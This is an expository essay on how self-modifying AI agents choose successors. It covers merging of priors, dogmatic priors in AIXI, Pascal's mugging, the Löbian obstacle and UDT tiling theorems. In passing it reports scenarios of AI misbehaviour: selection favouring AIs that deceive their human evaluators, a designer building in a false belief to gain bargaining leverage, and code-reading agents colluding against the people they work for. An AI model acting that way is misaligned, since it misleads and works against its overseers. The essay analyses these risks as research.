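The strongest reason not to worry about inherited priors is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Bayesians have long used it to answer the complaint that priors are merely subjective, as Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, explain. Take two agents with priors P and Q who both update by Bayes' rule. The theorem needs these conditions:

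- Both agents see the same evidence, and it accumulates without loss.
- The evidence would eventually settle every question on which they have opinions.
- P gives probability zero to everything that Q gives probability zero. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity of P with respect to Q.
- The probabilities obey the standard axioms, including the one for adding up infinitely many separate events.

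The agent with prior P then assigns probability 1 to the two merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero. If absolute continuity also holds in the other direction, both agents do.

The theorem covers even generalisations that no finite amount of evidence can prove. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies it to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A learner that gives positive weight to the true source of its observations will almost surely end up with the same probability for this hypothesis as someone who knew the source from the start. So if two designers' priors meet the theorem's conditions, it should matter little in the long run which of them builds the successor.

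Agents with different priors can take a very long time to agree, even when they see the same evidence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 on the next toss, and the other gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. But their probabilities for some claims about the coin's whole future, such as whether the share of heads will settle above a particular value, still differ by up to 23 points. That gap shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of tosses, so it would take roughly 340,000 tosses to shrink to one point.

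Opinions can also move apart before they come together. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives an example in which two agents agree that a coin is fair but give an unrelated claim G probabilities of 10% and 90%. Both give a 50% chance to a "match", meaning that G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. After both see the coin land heads, their probabilities for a match become 10% and 90%. If the agents were a designer and its successor, an engineer who compared their answers about the match before the toss would have found no difference.

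Absolute continuity is the condition most open to doubt. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is essentially necessary for merging. Nielsen and Stewart work out what happens when it holds only in part. For example, a designer might give a 10% chance to a coin being exactly fair and spread the other 90% smoothly over every possible bias. To save memory, it gives its successor only the smooth part. The successor can learn from any run of tosses, but it gives zero probability to the coin being exactly fair, as it does to every other exact bias.

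Nielsen and Stewart's result requires the designer to give a 90% chance to merging with its successor, a 10% chance to the largest disagreement between them growing towards its maximum, and no chance to any outcome in between. If the coin is fair, the designer will become nearly certain of that, while the successor will always give it zero probability. Their forecasts of the next toss will still agree, since both approach 50%. The disagreement would affect only decisions that depend on exact fairness, so a failure to merge is sometimes harmless.

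Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. Nobody has said which prior everyone else's should be absolutely continuous with respect to, and an agent with opinions about infinitely many possibilities often must give some of them probability zero. Merging also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, as it is usually read, concerns only what a Bayesian believes. A designer and its exact copy share the same prior, including its blind spots, so they satisfy every condition on priors from the start, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

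### A learner that never tries the alternative

Blackwell and Dubins's agents only observe. When an agent also acts, it partly chooses what evidence it gets, so a bad prior can survive even if it gives the truth a positive probability.

AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its universal prior gives every such environment some positive probability and typically favours those with shorter programs. How short a program is depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language barely matters, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts, such as AIXI.

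Leike and Hutter's construction, which they call a dogmatic prior, can protect any policy that a computer could follow. For the policy "never open the dam's spillway", with rewards measured from 0 to 1, the prior would include a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally as long as the AI obeys, but the reward is 0 forever after it disobeys once. They call that outcome hell. This hypothesis would have ten times the combined weight of all the ordinary ones, or about 91% of the total.

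Opening the spillway then has an expected reward of at most 0.09, even if the ordinary hypotheses predict the maximum reward. So the AI keeps the spillway shut as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. While it does, the hell hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so its weight never falls. If opening the spillway in heavy rain would save the dam, the AI cannot find out. It may still forecast very well, since AIXI's estimate of its own policy's reward converges on the truth, but it never learns what reward other policies would have brought.

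In a game that rewards AIXI for correctly guessing the next binary digit, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only one digit in three right, while random guessing would get half right.

The objection that nobody would choose such a prior is hard to make precise. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind it are unnatural, but they found it difficult to say what a natural one is. In the spillway example, a program written for an ordinary language needs only four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction takes roughly as many bits as describing the policy, and "never open the spillway" is short. Requiring short translations to some reference language would only move the problem to the choice of that language.

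The result also has limits. In certain environments where no mistake is permanent, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act well. An agent that cares only about its next reward also learns to guess digits, because threats about the future don't affect its choices.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent modified to do so, but it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A dogmatic designer would refuse to build a successor like that, because it estimates that the first experiment has a 91% chance of causing disaster. The successor would therefore lack the one feature that could expose the mistake. Watching a person open the spillway safely wouldn't convince this AI, because its prior predicts disaster only if the AI itself disobeys.

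### Pascal's mugging as an inherited fault

A dogmatic prior makes an agent too afraid to experiment, but an agent can also be too easily moved by extravagant promises, a problem Yudkowsky named in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gave a version with numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. He also values every extra happy day equally, without limit. He therefore expects an average return of 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

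A smaller probability would not have saved him, because the mugger could have named a bigger number. Priors that favour short descriptions are especially vulnerable to this. In the notation used in Yudkowsky's post, the five characters 3^^^3 stand for a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Describing such a number takes only a few extra symbols, which lower the probability of a promise far less than they raise its payoff.

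De Blanc (2009) turned this into a theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. Suppose an agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, as a universal prior does, and its utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit. Under mild technical conditions, the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies or between successors. A real program would have to stop the calculation somewhere, and the stopping point could determine what the AI does and what it builds, even if its programmers picked that point for speed.

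Now suppose that a designer does get a finite answer, as Pascal did. It calculates that a successor would miss out on an expected 99 happy days by refusing the mugger, so it builds one that pays. Yudkowsky observes that a mind working strictly by such a prior would have no standard for judging its answer wrong. Experience would help little, because even if a thousand muggers failed to deliver and made the next one less believable, he could make up for that by promising more.

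A CDT designer binds its successor to take one box, but this designer would calculate that it should not bind its successor to refuse muggers, even though a reputation for paying would attract more of them. False muggers can take only a limited number of wallets in total, and in the designer's calculation the tiny chance of meeting an honest mugger outweighs that loss.

The chance that refusing would trigger a huge reward could offset the chance that paying would, but according to the post, the two tiny probabilities would have to cancel exactly. The stakes are so large that any remaining difference would decide the choice.

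The simplest remedy, according to de Blanc, is to limit utility. If no outcome were worth more than a billion happy days, Pascal's one chance in 10 quadrillion would be worth at most a ten-millionth of a day. But a designer without such a limit would regard a successor that had one as indifferent to the largest stakes. The Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging* describes another remedy, the economist Robin Hanson's "leverage penalty", which changes the prior so that a hypothesis is less probable the more people it would put at one person's mercy. Yudkowsky objected that it might also dismiss hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention. Someone who already thinks paying is a mistake could adopt either remedy, but this designer doesn't think so.

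It is unclear whether any real AI would have this fault. In his comments on Yudkowsky's Arbital article, Paul Christiano wrote that problems like Pascal's mugging don't seem to come up for the systems he had in mind, which act in ways a human overseer would approve of. A reply to him describes a person who has never heard of the mugging and gives his AI a simplicity prior and a utility function that adds up benefits. The AI behaves sensibly throughout training, and someone mugs it into bizarre behaviour only once it is powerful. Nobody has run an experiment that would settle the disagreement. Asking a language model about the mugging is a poor test, because a model that has read about it can probably explain why one shouldn't pay, and that doesn't show how it would respond to an improbable promise in less familiar words.

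### When a designer would choose a different prior

Yudkowsky claimed only that Bayesian agents want successors with the same prior "by default". A designer may prefer a different prior if it thinks someone else's credences are better than its own, or if the successor's beliefs do more than describe the world.

The designer might, for example, use the prior to make up for a flaw elsewhere. Suppose the flood warner has a siren that sounds whenever the probability of a flood passes 50%, and the designer can't change that setting. With the costs given earlier, the siren ought to sound above 5%. The designer can fix this by multiplying the successor's starting odds on a flood by 19, because odds of 1 to 19, or 5%, then become even odds. The successor will badly overestimate the probability of a flood but give its warnings at the right times. If an engineer later resets the siren to 5% without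 correcting the prior, the town will get far too many warnings.

People's choices can also favour priors that no designer preferred. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their descendants while humans decide how much computing power each line receives. If an AI can gain resources both by being capable and by deceiving its human evaluators, selection favours both traits. By the same logic, if confident forecasts impressed evaluators, overconfident priors could spread because the lines that held them would receive more computing power.

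Bargaining gives a designer a reason to install a belief it knows to be false. Suppose a successor and a rival are disputing $100. They can agree on a split or go to court, where the winner takes everything and each side pays $20 in costs. The designer and the rival both think each side has an even chance of winning, so going to court is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. The rival will make one final offer. If the successor shares the designer's belief, the rival can offer slightly more than $30 and keep the rest.

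Suppose instead that the successor believes it has an 85% chance of winning. It now expects $65 from court and will refuse anything less. A rival that can read the successor's code will offer slightly more than $65, because the remaining $35 is still more than the $30 the rival expects from court. The designer has made its successor's forecast less accurate, raising the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to about 0.37, but it has also more than doubled the expected payment.

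The trick fails if the rival's designer uses it too. Both successors would then insist on at least $65 each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They would go to court and end up with $60 between them.

A successor that knew its chances were even could get an equally good deal by committing itself to refuse less than $65. The false belief is most useful for a successor that can't keep such a commitment, such as a CDT agent that would take $31 once the final offer was made.

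The belief must also survive contrary evidence to keep its advantage. A successor that lost case after case would lower its estimate, so the designer has a reason to make the prior extreme enough that no likely run of losses would change it. Unlike its designer, the successor doesn't know that the 85% is false, so when it builds an AI of its own, it will put p = 0.85 into the Brier calculation and choose q = 0.85, even if there is no longer anyone to bargain with.

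## A theorem-proving agent that cannot approve its equal

In the simplest set-up, an agent that reasons by strict proof can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. A Bayesian designer, by contrast, would usually choose a successor that shares its prior.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) while trying to describe agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. They called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Hugo Löb, whose theorem causes it.

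### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. It reasons in a formal theory T, which consists of axioms about arithmetic, the river and the gates, plus rules of inference. Its goal is to keep the lower town dry, and it moves a gate only after proving in T that this will do so. This rule is safe if T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which only means that T never proves a contradiction.

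The controller now plans to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same theory, T, and the same rule. Building the successor is an action, so the controller first needs a proof in T that building it will keep the town dry.

It can't get that proof by working out every gate movement in advance, because then it would have no use for a faster successor. A designer must be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict, just as a chess player can be sure that a grandmaster will beat her without being able to name a single move. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The designer therefore has to reason about all of the successor's possible gate movements at once. It can argue that the successor will act only after proving that the action keeps the town dry, so the town will stay dry. The difficulty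 is in concluding that the town will stay dry because the successor has proved it.

### Löb's theorem

Let □A stand for "T proves A". T can express this sentence if it contains enough arithmetic, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any such string. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states Löb's theorem for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers:

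If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The theorem also holds for stronger theories such as T. T can prove the sentence □A → A, which means "if T proves A, then A is true", only if T can prove A.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Assume that T proves □A → A.

1. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → A".
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → A, by step 1. It proves □L too, because it can check any given proof of L. Together these give a proof of A. T can carry out this whole argument, so T proves □L → □A.
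3. Combined with the assumption, this means that T proves □L → A.
4. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can check this proof of L, so it proves □L. With step 3, it proves A.

If A is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

### Where the designer gets stuck

Let b be any gate movement, and let A(b) be the sentence "if the successor makes movement b, the town stays dry".

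1. The designer knows the successor's code, so T proves that if the successor makes movement b, then □A(b).
2. The designer wants to conclude that if the successor makes movement b, the town stays dry. This is A(b).
3. The natural way to get there is to use □A(b) → A(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A(b) → A(b) only if it already proves A(b).
5. The designer would therefore have to prove A(b) some other way, for instance by checking each movement itself, which is the work it wanted to hand over.

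T would become inconsistent if we made the natural addition, an axiom saying that whatever T proves, with this axiom included, is true. The new theory would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 and therefore, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1. Anything follows from that, so the controller could prove that any action will keep the town dry, including emptying the reservoir onto it.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. A passage quoted in the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* describes a Gödel machine trying to make a slight change to its proof searcher. The machine must show that the new version will do at least as well as the old one. The obvious argument is that the new version will also make only rewrites it has proved useful, but this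 argument again requires the step from "proved" to "true".

### Successors that grow weaker

A designer can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Let PA+1 be PA with added axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, let PA+2 add the same for PA+1, and so on. A designer that reasons in PA+10 can approve a successor that reasons in PA+9, which can approve one that reasons in PA+8. The tenth successor reasons in plain PA and can't approve another PA agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare this to a telomere, the cap on the end of a chromosome, which gets shorter each time the cell divides.

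Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain of successors. A designer could use a theory that justifies trust in PA+n for every finite n, but its successor would have to use some particular n, perhaps a trillion, and each later successor would need a smaller one. Even if the levels continue far beyond the finite ones, every descending sequence of them ends after finitely many steps.

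The successor also loses some ability with each step down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player eventually wins, whatever order she cuts them in. PA can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can, because PA proves that PA has a proof for each height, and PA+1 adds that whatever PA proves is true. So a designer that knows every hydra will die may have to build a successor that can't prove it.

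### The chocolate program

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the difficulty to a toy program, X. Someone asks X either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can consult an oracle that knows which sentences PA proves. The versions of X in the table all say yes to chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept.

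| X accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|
| never | X wins, but can never be improved |
| Y has exactly the same code as X | X wins, but rejects a copy with one altered comment |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | X wins, but rejects itself |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | X accepts every program, so it loses |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | X wins and accepts itself |

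The version that looks for a proof that Y is a winner fails to accept itself for the same reason as the dam controller. PA would have to prove that every program it proves to be a winner is one. PA proves that a program that refuses chocolate is a loser, so it could then prove that it never proves this program to be a winner. PA would thereby prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

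The conditional version fails because it makes X accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate. Let A be the sentence "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". If PA proves A, then X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y must be one too, and A is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, whatever Y does, so X accepts Y.

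The last version counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X can't lose in one step, so if PA is sound, no Y that X accepts can either. Then X can't lose in two steps, so neither can Y, and the same argument applies to every number of steps. X accepts itself because it can't lose in fewer steps than itself.

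*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gets a similar result by changing the definition of a good program. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. If X accepts exactly the programs it can prove good, then X is good almost by definition, and PA can prove it. The post calls this fix brittle because X would reject a program that accepts a successor after proving only that the successor is provably good, even though that seems just as safe.

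With either repair, PA still cannot prove that every successor in the line will take the chocolate. People who already believe that PA is sound have to draw that conclusion by reasoning outside PA.

### Two constructions and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a line of agents to go on for ever without their theories falling below a set strength.

One approach uses an endless list of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, each with an axiom that whatever the next theory proves is true. No theory has such an axiom about itself, but the list looks the same from every point on it, so T0 can show that T1 proves everything T0 does. T0 can then prove that its own theorems are true, which makes it inconsistent. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a condition to each axiom, so that Tn can rely on the next theory only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction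 in ZF, a standard theory of sets. A computer can check this for any particular n, so each theory can still rely on the next. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, so T0 can no longer show that the list looks the same throughout.

The drawback is that T0 proves that ZF is inconsistent, which nearly all mathematicians believe to be false. T0 can prove that it would itself be inconsistent if the condition never failed, so it also proves that the condition fails somewhere, which means that ZF is inconsistent. A floodgate controller might never make a decision that depends on this theorem, but all of its successors would inherit it.

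The other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown whole number k to the theory. If k is above zero, whatever the theory proves is true once k is replaced by k − 1. Each handover therefore reduces trust by one step, from k to k − 1. The agent has no axiom specifying how large k is, though people studying the theory from outside can see that k could be as large as they like. This avoids the false theorem about sets, but it's unclear what an agent with a belief about k would be believing about the world.

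### Acting on what one has a right to assert

Weaver's (2013) *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* begins with a machine that builds an assistant whose only job is to search for proofs. The machine must establish A before it can act, and the assistant, which uses the same theory, reports that it has proved A. But the report establishes only that A is provable, so the machine must still fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can predict the result. The same problem arises in the machine's own reasoning if it finds a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

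Letting the machine act on □A as well as on A would solve both problems, but Weaver gives two more problems that it wouldn't solve. The machine may be able to prove that A(n) is provable for each number n, but not that A(n) holds for all n. Or it may be able to prove "either A is true or A is provable" but neither statement on its own.

Weaver therefore adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The machine can always infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. It also can't assume that every sentence either is or isn't assertible. With these restrictions, the theory can prove, without contradicting itself, that all its own theorems are assertible. If the machine is then allowed to act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A, all four problems disappear.

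This works only if the original axioms are true, not merely consistent. Weaver's example adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The resulting theory is consistent, but once it has the new predicate, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so the machine would then be free to do anything.

A successor that acts is harder to approve than an assistant, because the designer must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor will make. Weaver first suggests not letting the second agent act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean putting part of its source code off limits. His alternative is an endless sequence of agents, each with a slightly different condition for acting. The first agent must prove that its action will make success assertible to a certain level (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). Each later agent must prove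 this for one level lower, which is a stricter requirement. If the levels had definite values, they would eventually reach zero, so Weaver doesn't give them any. He admits that the system is nonstandard, and thinks the problem as posed is unlikely to have a standard solution.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) replaced proof with probability. Let P assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. Their reflection principle requires that whenever P(A) lies strictly between two numbers a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence stating this. The agent then knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not necessarily exactly.

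That small gap prevents a contradiction. Take the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If P gave it 40%, P would have to give 100% to the claim that this probability is below 50%. But that claim is the sentence itself, so its probability would be 100%, not 40%. By the same reasoning, if P gave it 60%, its probability would have to be zero. Only exactly 50% works, and the agent must then remain unsure whether the probability it assigns is 50% or a tiny amount less.

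Christiano and colleagues proved that such a P exists, but no program can compute one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also had no satisfactory design for an agent that would use it to choose actions. Researchers have since proved tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Logics without Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem needs only a few assumptions, which can hold for knowledge and belief as well as for proof. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists them: the agent can form self-referential sentences, it knows what follows from what it knows, it knows everything its logic proves, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it (positive introspection). The standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used in game theory and computer science, include positive introspection. The logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an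 agent knows is true, and the logics of belief assume that its beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach shows that these logics produce contradictions if the agent can form self-referential sentences.

He proposes two "Löb-safe" logics that give up positive introspection, so an agent can know or believe something without being aware that it does. In one version, the agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim.

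This plausibly describes people, but it doesn't help the dam controller. If the controller has a proof, it can check that it has one, so positive introspection is a fact about proof and can't be dropped.

The new logics also have a problem, because in them whatever the agent knows is still true and the agent still knows everything the logic proves. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know it, so the sentence is true. But this reasoning proves the sentence within the logic, so the agent does know it. This is a version of the paradox of the knower, which the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It doesn't use positive introspection, so if agents can form the sentences Ahrenbach has in mind, he will have to drop another principle from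 his logics of knowledge.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too easily can fail in a different way. Yudkowsky described one such failure, which he called the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 note.

Suppose the dam controller must eventually press a button to close a maintenance valve, but has no deadline. Each day, it can press the button or leave the matter to the next day's successor, as long as it can prove that someone will eventually press it. Its self-trust rule lets it treat whatever its successor proves as true. Today's controller reasons that tomorrow's successor will act only on a proof that someone will press the button. Since it treats that proof as true, it concludes that someone will press the button and that it can leave the button alone today. Every successor reasons the same way, so each has a proof that the button will be pressed, but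 none of them ever presses it.

The chocolate program can't fall into this trap, because its only requirement is never to refuse. The trap affects agents whose goal requires something to happen eventually. A deadline would remove the trap, because the last controller before the deadline would have to press the button itself. A small penalty for each day's delay would help an agent that compares its options, but not this controller, which accepts any option that comes with a proof.

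Weaver's line of acting agents seems open to the same trap. To activate the second agent, the first only needs to know that the second will do something its licence allows, and activating a third agent is allowed.

### How the standard of proof is passed on

A designer that acts only on proof must be able to prove that its successor's theory is trustworthy, so its own axioms and standard of proof limit what it can build. Suppose the controller's axioms include the claim that the upstream dam can't crack. Its successors will probably inherit this claim, and evidence against it may do more harm than good. If the controller added "the dam has cracked" to its premises, it would have a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A Bayesian that had given a crack some small probability could instead raise that probability when water came through.

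A self-trust rule that is too strict can cause stagnation, because the agent rejects its equals or builds weaker and weaker successors. If the rule is unsound because it is too lax, the agent may accept every successor or leave the button to the next agent forever. Neither fault is likely to correct itself, because the strict agent can't prove that a looser rule would be safe, and an agent with an inconsistent theory can prove that its own rule is perfect.

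People will notice stagnation more easily than unsoundness, because a stagnating AI turns down upgrades that look fine to its engineers, while an unsound one has a proof for every successor it approves. Engineers can also get around stagnation by installing a successor by hand. Trying to fix stagnation could itself cause unsoundness, since the simplest fix for an AI that won't trust its own theory is to add an axiom saying that the theory is sound.

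### Whether a real AI would need proof

Critics object that real AI systems don't act on proof. People predict their own future behaviour well enough by extrapolating from experience, and an AI could do the same. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs, even though no general method could settle every such question. One critic suggested requiring a safety proof with every self-modification. This would exclude some safe modifications that can't be proved safe, but he didn't think that would be much of a restriction.

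A defender of the research replied that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began by requiring a safety proof. The obvious version of that rule excludes every successor that uses the same rule. Success in verifying ordinary software doesn't resolve this problem, because an engineer who verifies a braking system isn't trying to show that everything provable in her own mathematics is true.

The defender also argued that ordinary confidence may not be enough for an AI that modifies itself a billion times. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about a thousand would. To have a 99% chance of getting them all right, the AI could accept a risk of only about one in 100 billion per change. The defender knew of no way other than formally verified proof for a human to be that confident in most of the changes.

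That argument is strongest if mistakes are permanent. If someone can detect and reverse a bad change, more risk is acceptable in each change. A company that trains a few models a year needs much less certainty about each one than an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. A formal proof about a floodgate is also only as reliable as the axioms that describe the river. For AI systems built the way they are now, the critics seem to have the stronger case.

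A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggested allowing a small risk at each handover, as long as the risks shrink fast enough. If the first handover carried a 1% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total could never exceed 2%. The post's author replied that one would still need a reason to trust the probabilities on exactly these safety questions. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects to the set-up itself, arguing that a purely formal system of symbols is a poor model of how an agent in the world reasons, and that a better model would remove the basis for the difficulty.

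Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the obstacle to stop anyone from building AI. They were trying to understand how a rational agent could coherently trust its own reasoning, and they considered their constructions only a partial answer. According to the wiki entry *Löb's Theorem*, the obstacle was a major focus at MIRI from roughly 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after the discovery of logical induction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine explains it as a market in which sentences have prices and no trader with limited computing power and bounded risk can make unlimited profits.

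Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't prove that such agents would approve their own copies. Demski has since lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that every action is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

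### Löb's theorem in 2026

Some recent work on cooperation uses Löb's theorem to an agent's advantage. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. To see why, let A be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves A, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, and both programs cooperate. The chocolate program accepted every loser for much the same reason, but here the self-fulfilling proof leads to the result the designers wanted. The argument also works for programs with different code, as long as each can prove what the other will do.

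This FairBot may have to search forever, so researchers use versions that stop once proofs exceed a length k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) relies on a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which guarantees that two copies of such a program will cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem. He also warns that AI agents that can read each other's code could use such proofs to collude against the people they work for.

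Other papers treat the theorem as a limit on self-improvement. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses it to argue that a system generally can't certify its own reasoning without moving to a substantially stronger theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the obstacle as related to its own theorem about automated gates that accept or reject successors.

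Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, accept that the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor. In their design, the system simulates a proposed successor for a limited number of steps and judges it by its behavior. They require only approximate trust over those steps, so a successor could pass and still fail on the next one.

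## Agents that maximise expected utility and approve their own copies

An agent that maximises expected utility can approve a successor if it expects that no other successor would do better. It doesn't need a proof that the successor reasons soundly. Such agents escape the Löbian obstacle, but they might still not keep their own design. Demski and colleagues give what they believe are the first published tiling theorems for agents using updateless decision theory (UDT), though they describe their proofs as sketches.

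UDT is a natural place to look, because a UDT agent, unlike a CDT or EDT agent, shouldn't need to bind its later selves.

### Policies that rewrite themselves

In this work, a policy is a table that lists one action for every observation the agent might make. An observation includes the agent's memories. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they change other entries in the table.

Suppose the dam controller's table has two entries. At low water, the controller keeps the gates shut and rewrites its response to high water from "open fully" to "open halfway". The entry for high water still reads "open fully", but the rewrite overrides it.

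The effective policy is the table that produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. One finds it by replacing each self-modifying action with one that looks the same but rewrites nothing, and writing the changes directly into the table. At low water, the controller keeps the gates shut and only imitates a rewrite. At high water, it opens the gates halfway. Demski and colleagues picture a robot that pretends to work on its own circuits with a soldering iron, so convincingly that no observer could tell.

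In this much simplified set-up, rewrites always succeed and the agent changes entries in a table, whereas a real program would edit its source code and have to work out what the edit does.

### Two formulas and two buttons

Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 and revised it a year later. Let π be the agent's own policy, u its utility, and E an expectation under its prior, before it has observed anything. The first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to one observation o at a time:

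π(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π(o) = a)

Here argmaxₐ picks out the action a for which the expectation is highest. The agent works out how well things would go if it responded to o with each available action, and takes the best. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once:

π = argmaxᵣ E(u | π = r)

where r ranges over all possible policies.

The two versions give different results in a game with a red button and a green one. The agent presses a button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and has it press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

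UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green twice. UDT 1.0 has to guess what it does in the other round. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red there, green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1 and red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, so it presses red. If it makes the same guess in both rounds, it presses red twice and gets $5. It prefers red whenever it thinks the chance of red in the other round is above two thirds. The problem would not arise if the two rounds looked identical to the agent, because one entry in the table would cover both.

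### Choosing the whole policy at once

The first theorem assumes only policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A world that punishes agents for walking east can be fair, because an agent can walk somewhere else, but one that punishes them for being written in C++ is unfair.

**Theorem 1.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

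1. Take any self-modifying policy m, and let eff(m) be its effective policy.
2. eff(m) contains no rewriting, so it is its own effective policy.
3. So m and eff(m) have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility.
4. For every self-modifying policy, there is therefore one without self-modification that is just as good.

Fairness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it fails if someone can read the agent's code and rewards the agent only for actually rewriting it. It fails for the paperclip maximiser and the thumbtack maximiser that merge their goals to form an alliance, since pretending to merge would earn no trust. It may often fail for AI systems that can inspect each other too.

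Another reason Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem is that a single calculation fixes every response in advance, so no part of the agent ever has to trust another part. That goes against the Vingean principle, and no powerful agent would have the computing resources for the calculation.

### Choosing one action at a time

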